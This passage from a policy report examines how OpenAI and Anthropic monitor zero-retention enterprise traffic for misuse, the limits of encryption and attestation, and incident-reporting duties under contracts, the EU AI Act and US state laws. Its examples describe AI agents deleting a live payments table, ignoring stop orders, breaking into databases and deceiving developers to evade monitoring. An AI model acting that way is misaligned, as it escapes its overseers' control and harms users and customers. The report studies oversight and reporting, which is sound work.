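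As under Legacy ZDR, file uploads, code execution on Anthropic's machines and the connector that links Claude to outside tools still work but fall outside the arrangement. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block these features. A programmer at the bank could therefore add file uploads to an agent and start leaving documents with Anthropic without seeing an error message.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and all the data stays within its environment. For Bedrock customers, this replaces the arrangement in which AWS employees may review the Fable models' inputs and outputs. The beta did not yet include Microsoft Foundry, although Anthropic had promised support for it in September.

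### What each developer learns, and what happens if the customer does nothing

OpenAI learns the risk category and severity that a customer's traffic has matched, and can act on this without waiting for the customer. If a bank leaves its alert unopened for a week, OpenAI can still decide the signal justifies a restriction.

It is less clear what Anthropic learns. It says in its announcement that flags "go directly to the customer and their people take it from there". It does not say whether its own staff receive a notice, even one as short as OpenAI's, or what happens if the customer ignores a flag. Under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy. If it also keeps Safety Cases, it will know about as much as OpenAI. Otherwise, a Safety Case that nobody opens may have no effect. On Bedrock and Google's platform, where another company runs the detection,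 Anthropic may hear nothing unless that company or the customer contacts it.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Rollout planned for September 2026; since listed in OpenAI's documentation | Public beta since 24 November 2026 |
| Where the content stays | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's encrypted logs under Private Retention | The customer's cloud storage |
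| Who runs the automated review | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| What the developer's staff receive | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
| Who investigates | The customer, which may share content with OpenAI | The customer |
| If the customer ignores the alert | OpenAI can still act against the account | No consequence specified in the announcement |

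The difference matters more for misbehaviour than for misuse. A bank that discovers a stolen key can cancel it, which solves most of the problem even if the developer never hears of it. But the bank cannot repair a fault in the model, and other customers are exposed to the same fault. If agents at ten companies began breaking into databases their users never asked them to touch, OpenAI would receive ten signals and might notice that they arrived in the same month. It could not tell from a category such as "cyberattack" whether ten thieves or one defect had caused them, unless its categories separate what people ask for from what the model does unprompted. Under Anthropic's system, each company would receive its own Safety Case and could not see the other nine.

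It is also uncertain how much misbehaviour either system would flag. OpenAI's example is an agent that ignores an order to stop. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's monitoring can identify agents that exceed their users' intentions, such as by exploiting a software flaw to enter an internal database. The behaviour in both examples stands out, but the agent that deleted the bank's payments table had a valid password and ran a common command. Anthropic's published list of signals covers weapons, hacking and stolen credentials, and nothing in it clearly describes what that agent did.

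### How software can process text that staff cannot read

Both systems require software to analyse text that the developer's employees must not see. A company can forbid its employees to look, but customers then have to trust the rule and every employee it covers. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, and that others can audit them.

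Encryption makes stored text unreadable without a key. A customer usually keeps its key in a key management service, which decrypts data for approved programs and logs each use. The customer can approve the monitoring program, refuse everyone else and withdraw its approval later. If a thief copies the storage, or an employee of the developer gets into it, they get only scrambled data. But the monitoring program cannot look for patterns in scrambled data, so it has to decrypt the text. The key service does not track what the program does next, so if the program passed a copy to an employee, the log would record only one authorised use.

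*Confidential computing* protects the text during this step. A computer's administrator can ordinarily inspect the memory of any program running on it. Some processors can encrypt a program's memory and block access from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. The developer can then run the monitoring program on its own machines without being able to read the text it processes. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from several such designs. The hardware also doesn't restrict what the program sends out, so a program written to forward every prompt would still do so.

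*Remote attestation* lets the customer check which program is inside. The processor calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The bank compares this hash with the hash of the version it has approved, and can set its key service to release the decryption key only when the two match. The bank then has good evidence that the approved version is running on a genuine chip.

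That evidence is useful only if an auditor has read the version's source code, made sure that it sends out nothing beyond the permitted alert, and confirmed that it produces a program with the same hash. Attestation also doesn't measure how well the program detects attacks, so a classifier that misses half of them can still pass the check.

Updates make this harder. Attackers change their methods, so developers keep revising their classifiers, and every revision produces a new hash. The bank must have each version examined or accept the developer's word for it, and during a long examination it would be running an outdated detector. Tetali lists software updates, appeals, incidents and where to set trust boundaries as challenges for such designs.

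OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's announcement both promise customers control over the encryption keys for the stored copy of their content, but neither mentions confidential computing or attestation. The model still has to process each prompt in readable form on machines that the developer or a cloud company runs. During those few seconds, the customer relies on the same assurances as under ordinary ZDR.

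### Is it still zero retention?

The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic's new system still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Text that ordinary ZDR would have discarded stays in storage, and Anthropic's software has standing permission to scan it. The system therefore does not meet the needs of customers that chose ZDR because they wanted no record at all.

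The developers can reply that classifiers have always scored ZDR traffic, so an automated check is nothing new, and that the customer decides where the record is stored and who may open it. The Stack adds that customers can apply their own retention policies. This is a good answer for a bank, which already guards large archives of sensitive records. It is less satisfying for a small law firm that previously kept no log of its conversations with a model. The firm now has an archive that a thief could steal or an opposing party could demand in court, and the firm, not the developer, has to defend it.

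### Who does the investigating

Gogia observed that zero retention shifts the burden of forensic work to the customer. He also cautioned that Private Safety Processing detects misuse but does not give a company a forensic record, which OpenAI had never claimed it did. The customer has to keep usable records, pay for them and employ someone who can interpret an alert. Large banks have security teams on duty around the clock, but a software company of twenty people may have no security staff, and a weekend alert could go unread until Monday. The later discussion of diagnosis from limited data addresses how many of those alerts would be false.

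When customers do follow up on an alert, they are often better placed than the developer to investigate it. A bank's staff, for example, can ask their security team whether it was running a test, and can check whether a deletion happened and whether the agent had permission. A developer could not settle these questions from API traffic alone. The customer's advantage is greatest for misbehaviour, because those cases usually depend on what the user wanted and what the agent was allowed to do.

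The customer has less reason to pass on what it finds. Its problem ends when it has cancelled the key or switched off the agent, and telling the developer takes time and may be embarrassing. Anthropic's announcement does not oblige the customer to report the outcome of a Safety Case. OpenAI's customers have a somewhat stronger motive, because they may need to share content to get a restriction lifted, but they have that motive only if OpenAI takes action.

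### When the customer is the wrongdoer

An alert that goes only to the customer is useless if the customer is behind the misuse. A dishonest company could read its Safety Cases to find out which of its methods the software had detected, then change them. A dishonest employee with access to the alerts could delete the ones about their own work.

Both developers limit this risk by choosing which customers get the arrangement. OpenAI approves customers for ZDR individually, and Anthropic offers its system to eligible organisations. API key theft also differs from customer dishonesty, because a stolen key lets the thief send requests but does not by itself give access to the security team's alerts. The customer is therefore the right recipient of alerts about this kind of theft, which is one of Anthropic's main reasons for monitoring businesses.

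OpenAI's design handles the remaining cases better. A dishonest customer can withhold the content but cannot stop OpenAI from receiving the category and severity, and OpenAI can restrict the account on that basis. If the customer insists that the activity was legitimate and declines to share the conversations, OpenAI has to decide with very little information and without having read them. It can also resort to Safety Retention, but only after warning the customer.

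### Who can check the claims

Gogia considers the design entirely workable, since security teams have used indicators derived from raw data for a generation. He thinks the hard part is verification. In August, The Next Web noted that the technical details were not yet public. A white paper can explain how a system should work, but a customer also needs to know that the running software matches the description.

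Customers can test some of this themselves. A bank could have its security team harmlessly imitate the thief's week, with the same spacing between requests, and see whether an alert arrives. It could also check its key service's log to see how often the monitoring program decrypts the content. Regulators and academics cannot run these tests, because private companies hold both the content and the detailed alerts. Anthropic's September announcement came with no figures on how much misuse the system catches or how often it flags innocent work, so outsiders cannot yet compare it with the 30-day store that it partly replaces.

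## The case for making customers report: what contracts say

Customers see the effects of a model's actions, including some that monitoring software was not designed to recognise. A bank, for example, would notice that its payments table was missing even if no classifier had flagged the deletion. Customers could therefore share responsibility for reporting misbehaviour to the developer. Developers can create this duty by contract before any law requires it, because customers accept a developer's terms when they sign up and the developer can revise the standard terms for all of them at once. Reporting also avoids much of the dispute over stored content, since the customer can describe what happened without handing over the conversation.

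### What OpenAI and Anthropic require now

OpenAI's Services Agreement (OpenAI, 2025) already requires customers to "promptly notify OpenAI" if they learn of unauthorised access to their account or to the services. The same sentence appears in the version (OpenAI, 2026) that the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, approved in April 2026 and that the reseller Carahsoft publishes. The sentence sets no deadline in hours or days. Under it, a bank would have to report a stolen API key but not the agent that deleted the payments table, because that agent was using the bank's own account with the bank's permission.

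Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the customer decides what access and instructions an agent gets, must supervise it and is responsible for what it does. If an agent makes a payment in error, the customer must promptly raise the error with the bank or payment provider, which may be able to reverse the payment but cannot correct the model. The terms do not require the customer to tell OpenAI. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an undated agreement that appears to be older than the Services Agreement, also do not require customers to report misbehaviour by the model.

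OpenAI invites customers to report safety problems but does not require them to. It also advises customers to give their end users an easy way to report faults and to have a person read those reports. It does not ask customers to pass what they learn on to OpenAI.

OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' conduct and for any reporting the law requires. Those reports go to whichever authority the law names, and if no law applies, the customer doesn't have to report to anyone. OpenAI has no stored text from these customers, so it would benefit more from their reports than from other customers'.

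Anthropic's *K12 terms*, which cover schools, require the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its compliance with the usage policy. This helps Anthropic learn of problems only if it already has a reason to ask, and the requests concern the customer's conduct, not Claude's.

Anthropic demands far more of security professionals who want its models with fewer cyberattack safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, the highest for testing critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic verifies each applicant's identity and requires data retention unless the organisation has an exemption. Organisations must attest to security controls, which at the two higher levels include background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. A firm that wants to use this access for clients needs separate approval for each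 service and must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations.

The published conditions do not require participants to report harmful actions by Claude, though participants also accept separate programme terms. If Claude strayed from a client's network into someone else's during a test, Anthropic would have a named person to call, but those conditions would not oblige that person to report the incident. Adding the duty would probably not deter many applicants. Even with the existing conditions, Anthropic says high demand is delaying reviews for the middle level.

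### What the developer owes in return

Developers promise customers some information, mostly about data and accounts. In a passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Data Processing Addendum*, OpenAI promises to protect personal data against loss and unauthorised access and to notify the customer "without undue delay". Under the Business Terms, it makes reasonable efforts to warn a customer before suspending the customer's account. But it does not warrant "that defects will be corrected", and it does not promise to answer a customer that reports a fault, such as a bank reporting a deleted table, or to tell other customers about the fault.

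The Business Terms contain a fuller reporting procedure, but it is for lawsuits. OpenAI promises to indemnify customers (cover their costs) if someone sues them over intellectual property infringement by its services. To claim this protection, the customer must give prompt written notice, cooperate with the investigation, and preserve and share the relevant content. A standard AI contract therefore already contains most of what an incident clause needs. The customer also has a strong financial reason to follow the procedure.

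### The US government's clause

Contracts between large companies are rarely public, but governments publish the terms on which they buy. In the United States, these terms have so far focused on what the seller must tell the government. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) traces part of this policy to a July 2025 executive order against ideological bias in AI models. In December, the White House budget office issued guidance that included transparency, documentation and disclosure duties for AI contractors.

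The GSA then drafted a clause for its own contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, applied to all purchases of AI capabilities. After industry objected, the agency published a narrower draft in June and a final text in the autumn. The final clause took effect on 19 October, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing rules that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

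The final clause requires a contractor to tell the government's contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The contractor also has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails, increases bias, or makes its answers less accurate (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Both rules require the seller to inform the buyer, so neither requires an agency whose AI agent has deleted the wrong records to tell the company that trained the model.

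The June draft had more detailed rules for incidents affecting companies that handle government data. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* lists notice within 72 hours, daily updates until the incident was resolved, logs kept for at least 90 days and a form for the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The draft also required the government to give a contractor written notice, time for a remedy and enough information to understand the complaint before making the contractor pay the costs of removing a biased model. Crowell & Moring regard this as a protection for contractors, but it would also have given contractors evidence of how their models behaved in use.

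### A sample incident clause

The following illustrative clause was written for this discussion and does not come from any contract. It combines the notice-and-preserve procedure in OpenAI's indemnity terms with the GSA's 72-hour period.

> 1. **Trigger.** The Customer must notify the Developer when the Customer's staff have reason to believe that the Model took an action its user had not requested or the Customer had forbidden, and that the action caused, or nearly caused, loss of data or money, unauthorised access to a system, or injury.
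> 2. **Deadline.** The Customer must send a first notice within 72 hours of forming that belief and a fuller account within 14 days.
> 3. **Facts.** The first notice must give the model version, the time, any request identifiers, the task, the action, the permissions the Model had and the effect. It need not include prompts or responses.
> 4. **Records.** The Customer must keep logs of the Model's actions for 180 days. After a notice, both parties must keep any records they hold of the incident until the Developer closes the case.
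> 5. **Content.** The Developer may read content relating to the incident only with the Customer's consent, and may use it only to investigate and correct the fault.
> 6. **Confidentiality.** The Developer may warn others about the fault but must not identify the Customer. Either party may make any report that the law requires.
> 7. **No penalty.** A notice is not an admission of fault. The Developer must not suspend the Customer or claim damages because of it, except to stop continuing harm or where the Customer intended the harm.
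> 8. **Reply.** The Developer must acknowledge the notice within two working days and report its findings within 30 days.
> 9. **Resale.** A Customer that resells the Model must include these terms in its own contracts. Any later customer may notify the Developer directly.

The reporting trigger is something an engineer can observe. The triggers in the OpenAI and GSA texts, "unauthorised access" and "material violation", require a security or legal judgement, which can take longer than the 72 hours allowed. Requiring actual or narrowly avoided harm excludes the faulty code that programmers correct every day. Including near misses will increase the number of notices, but a deletion that failed only because the password had expired reveals the same fault as one that succeeded.

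Some damage stays hidden for months, so the reporting deadline runs from when staff suspect the model of misbehaving, and the customer has to keep its action logs even before it knows of an incident. The 90-day period in the GSA's June draft would barely be long enough for an error that an auditor finds after three months.

Paragraph 5 contains a permission as well as a restriction. OpenAI promises in its Business Terms not to use customer content to develop or improve its services. If a customer sent in a conversation as evidence of damage a model had caused, this promise, read literally, would prevent OpenAI from using the conversation to retrain that model.

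### The clause applied to the bank

Suppose the bank's agent deletes the payments table on a Tuesday afternoon. Staff restore it from a backup that evening, and on Wednesday morning an engineer finds the agent's command in the database log. The bank now has until Saturday morning to send a first notice. A few lines are enough to give the model version, the time, the request to clear old test data, the deletion of the live table, the password that worked on both systems and the hours of lost service.

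If the bank uses the API with default logs, the developer can set aside the matching requests before they expire and read them with the bank's consent. They might show that an earlier reply had identified the database as the production system and that the agent continued anyway, which would suggest a fault in the model. If nothing the agent received distinguished the two systems, the bank's set-up is the more likely cause.

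Under zero data retention (ZDR), the bank must supply the record of the session from its own logs. A bank that reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock could send its notice to the developer under paragraph 9, even though its contract is with AWS.

If the agent had instead altered figures and an auditor found the error only after the developer's log had expired, the bank's action log would still show what the agent changed, but perhaps not what it had read first. The developer might then have to reproduce the fault with invented data.

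### Liability and admission of fault

A customer may have little to gain from reporting. Under the Business Terms, neither side generally has to compensate the other for lost profits, and total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. If the bank had paid $200,000 in fees and the deletion cost it $2 million, it could normally recover no more than $200,000, and only if it showed that OpenAI was at fault.

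The bank may also have something to lose by reporting. The customer agrees to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from the customer's own applications, and the cap does not apply to this indemnity. If account holders sued OpenAI over missing payments, the bank might have to cover OpenAI's costs as well as its own. If the bank had admitted in a notice to OpenAI that the agent's password worked on the production system, that notice would be useful evidence for the account holders.

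Paragraph 7 cannot remove this risk, because it only stops the developer from treating a notice as an admission. Account holders and regulators did not sign the contract, so it does not bind them. The bank's lawyers would want to check the notice before it went out, and they might cut the sentence about the password, leaving the developer without information it needs to understand what happened. The notice adds only a modest risk for the bank, because its database log records the same facts and a court could order the bank to produce the log. The risk is greater for a company whose notice contains the only clear account of what went wrong.

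### Suspension of the account

A customer might also fear losing access to the model. OpenAI may suspend an account to prevent a "credible risk of harm or liability", and a report that an agent has run out of control describes such a risk. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, exclude liability for anything a customer loses through a suspension, including data and profits.

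Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* shows how disruptive losing access can be. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts, and the company complained that it could appeal only through an online form. The cutoff was apparently a false alarm, and Anthropic later restored access. The company had not reported an incident, so the case does not show that Anthropic punishes customers who do. But a manager who has read about it may prefer to fix a problem without reporting it.

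A promise never to suspend a customer who reports would be unsafe. The developer must be able to stop an agent that is still deleting files, and a criminal could send a notice just to avoid suspension. The sample clause makes exceptions for both cases, but it lets the developer decide whether harm is continuing and whether the customer intended it. A customer worried about suspension would want a person to review that decision within hours.

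### Secrets and ownership of the logs

Incident notices reveal how a company uses AI and where its controls are weak. OpenAI would probably have to keep them confidential, because its Business Terms already protect customer content and other information whose sensitivity is reasonably obvious. A promise of confidentiality is less reassuring to customers that compete with the developer. Paragraph 3 reduces what the customer must reveal, but even a description of the agent's task and permissions can be sensitive.

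A company that wants to report misbehaviour may not own the evidence. Under the GSA's June draft, the outputs that belong to the government included logs and metadata. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for firms that sell to federal agencies, asked that contractors be allowed to keep telemetry and security logs that contain no government data. According to Wiley, the final clause excludes some system-generated information from the government's outputs. A log of what an agent did with government records would probably still belong to the agency, so a contractor would need permission to send it to the developer. An incident clause in government contracts should grant that permission in advance, at least for a redacted log.

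### Chains of resale

Many organisations that use a model have no contract with its developer. A hospital may buy scheduling software from a small company that accesses the model through a cloud provider. If the software cancels the wrong appointments, the hospital will complain to the software company, which may fix its own prompts without telling the cloud provider or the developer.

Passing the duty down through every contract is difficult. The GSA's June draft tried to reach the whole supply chain, including developers that might not be party to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The Coalition objected that most contractors only use or integrate someone else's model and cannot force the developer to change its standard terms. It asked for a safe harbour that would protect contractors from liability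 when a developer refused to cooperate.

In the final text, the GSA limited these obligations to subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote, in comments that Will quotes, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This limit makes sense for protecting data, but for fault reporting it can leave out the company that most needs the reports, because a developer whose model runs entirely on a cloud provider's machines may never handle the data.

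Anthropic avoids the problem in its cyber programme by dealing with the user directly. An organisation that reaches Claude through a cloud company or another platform must link that account to one with Anthropic and accept the programme's terms. Doing the same for every user of every AI product would be expensive and intrusive. The last sentence of paragraph 9 is a cheaper substitute, since it lets the hospital bypass two intermediaries and write to the developer. But it gives the hospital a right to report without requiring it to do so, and the hospital may not know which model its scheduling software uses. If the model is one that anyone can download, there may be no contract of sale in which to include the clause.

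### Enforcement

A developer cannot easily enforce a contract clause that requires customers to report incidents the developer has no other way of seeing. It would learn of a breach only if the incident became public, and its main remedy would be to drop a paying customer. The clause would work best with large companies, whose legal departments keep track of such duties, and worst with start-ups that accept standard terms without reading them.

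Developers also have reasons not to ask for reports. Each one takes staff time to investigate, and a developer that has received ten notices of the same fault can no longer say it was unaware of the problem. Customers with enough bargaining power could press for the clause themselves, especially for the reply promised in paragraph 8. The large banks that helped shape Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards negotiated who may hold and read their content, so they could plausibly negotiate this clause too. A company of twenty people would have to wait for the developer to add it to its standard terms.

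## The case for making customers report: what the law requires

Lawmakers who favour mandatory reporting doubt that companies will agree to it voluntarily, since developers and customers both have reasons to avoid it. A statute can bind every company, so no developer loses business by asking for reports that its competitors don't. It can also require that a copy of each report go to a public authority, and set a fine for failing to report.

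California's legislature made part of this argument in the findings at the start of its law SB 53, reproduced by the archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of the EU's reporting rule.

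The EU's AI Act requires some customers to report harm. But California, New York and Illinois require only the developer to report, and the developer often cannot see what happened.

### The customer's duty in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main reporting rules cover *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that generally count as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry complaints that many terms in this definition are vague or undefined.

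Suppose an employer discovers that its software for ranking job applicants has been marking down everyone whose CV mentions a disability. This probably breaches EU law on equal treatment, which would make it a serious incident. The European Commission's *Article 26*, the current text of the customer's duties, requires the employer to immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. Even before any harm is certain, if the employer has reason to think that normal use of the software may create a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the software.

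Customers must also monitor the system and keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Developers typically keep API content for 30 days, so a customer may still have the evidence after the developer has deleted its own copy. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that EU financial law already sets.

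These requirements would almost certainly not apply to the bank's coding agent from the earlier example, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose and maintaining internal software is not a high-risk use. This is so even though deleting a table of payment data may do more damage than a biased ranking of ten applicants.

Even for high-risk systems, the report may not reach the company that trained the model. In these articles, the provider is the company that sells the finished system or puts it into use under its own name. If a small software firm built the hiring tool on Claude, the employer reports to that firm, and Article 26 does not require anyone to tell Anthropic. If the employer built the tool itself, the employer is the provider. Article 25 requires the software firm and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply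 with the Act. That agreement could also commit the firm to passing incident reports to the supplier, but Article 25 does not require this.

### What the system's maker must do

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for problems after sale. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the system performs throughout its life (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024). The data may come from customers or other sources, and the effort must be proportionate to the risk. The maker of the hiring tool could, for instance, ask employers each quarter how many applicants from each group the tool had rejected, without needing to read any CVs.

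Article 73 then requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely. It has at most 15 days for most incidents, 10 for a death, and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a *widespread infringement*. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people across several member states. The first report may be incomplete.

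These limits run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This may mean that the provider's time limit starts when the customer becomes aware, in which case a customer that waits 12 days to tell the provider leaves it three days to report. Or the phrase may cover only cases in which the customer must file the report itself because it cannot reach the provider. The second reading fits better with a later paragraph, which uses the same words for whoever submits an incomplete first report. The first would give providers a strong reason to demand prompt notice in their contracts.

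According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 treats a provider as unreachable if it does not answer a customer within 24 hours. The provider's duties then pass to the customer, which could have to investigate software that it did not write and cannot inspect.

The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A software firm that uses another company's model through an API may be unable to follow this rule, because the model's developer decides when to update or retire the model.

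### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force six days before the high-risk rules were due to begin. The Omnibus changed the dates on which parts of the Act begin to apply. Article 26 is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The copy of the Omnibus published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, contains no changes to the wording of Articles 26, 55 or 73 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

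Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In practice they bind almost nobody yet, because they cover only high-risk systems and the EU postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Another amended article exempts systems on the market before the new dates unless their makers later change the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the reporting rules for years. Replacing its underlying model might bring it under them, depending on what counts as a significant change. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

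The Omnibus also made two smaller changes to reporting. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance, including a template, for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, that company will usually report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, for example, the AI Office would receive any incident reports and could compare them with what it knows about OpenAI's models.

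### The most capable general models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already imposes a reporting duty on companies that train general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These companies must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The duty applies whether or not the customer's use is high-risk, so an incident involving the bank's coding agent could qualify if the harm was serious enough. The deleted payments table, which staff restored the same evening, probably would not. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

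Article 55 does not set a deadline in days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, gives more detail. A developer may show that it complies with the Act by signing the code or in some other way.

Signatories accept that their own logs will not reveal everything. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users, companies building on the model and other third parties clear ways to report incidents. These measures suit a developer that cannot see what its customers do, because they require no stored content and work even if the model runs on someone else's machines. But they depend on other people choosing to disclose what they know, and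 the code does not oblige customers to report.

Signatories must submit a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes this for infrastructure disruption. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

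A signatory's report should cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. A developer whose customer has zero data retention would need the customer's help with all three. The Commission has anticipated part of this difficulty. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm group act legal, the Commission expects developers to track relevant information before an incident, because it considers that evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of one. The Commission also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts this will hold in practice.

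### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws share most of their definitions. Each applies to a *frontier developer*, a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each requires the developer to report a *critical safety incident*, a term that covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
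- harm results from a *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain unsupervised crimes or an escape from human control;
- people lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
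- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The bank's deleted table fits none of these categories. It still would not count if the agent had lied to the bank's engineers to cover up the deletion, because the fourth category covers only deception of the developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes a similar criticism of California's threshold for catastrophic risk, and adds that it is unclear what a report will lead to.

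New York considered a definition much closer to ordinary misbehaviour. An earlier version of its bill, on the New York State Senate's website, counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been hurt. The final law, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), follows California's definition instead.

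California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois' SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also sets 72 hours from the point of reasonable belief and, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50, takes effect on the same day as New York's law. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

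These reporting rules do not require customers to report anything. Customers can use the form that each state must provide for the public, but officials only have to review developers' reports and may ignore the rest. None of the laws requires officials to pass a report from the public on to the developer. If a hospital told the state of Illinois that a model had injured a patient, the developer, which could retrain the model, might not find out.

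Other companies also learn little from the reports, which all three states exempt from public records requests. In California, the legislature and governor may receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The public gets an annual summary without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, recognised that developers may know little about some incidents. Her approval statement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that a developer's report may describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company has modified the model. The final reporting section omits this sentence. It does let a developer amend its report later, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law, 2026) lets a developer argue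 that someone else was responsible for the harm. Both provisions make it easier to report early, but neither gives the developer a right to ask the other company what happened.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | What starts the clock | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | The customer, which tells the system's provider first, then the authority | The customer identifies a serious incident | Immediately | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
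| AI Act, Article 72 | The provider of a high-risk system, which monitors it after sale | None; the duty is continuous | None | Formally since 2 August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The same provider, which reports to a national authority or the AI Office | The provider or, where applicable, the customer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | As for Article 72 |
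| AI Act, Article 55 | The developer of a model with systemic risk, which reports to the AI Office | Not specified | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Voluntary, since 2025 |
| California SB 53 | The frontier developer | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
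| New York RAISE Act | The frontier developer | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The frontier developer | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

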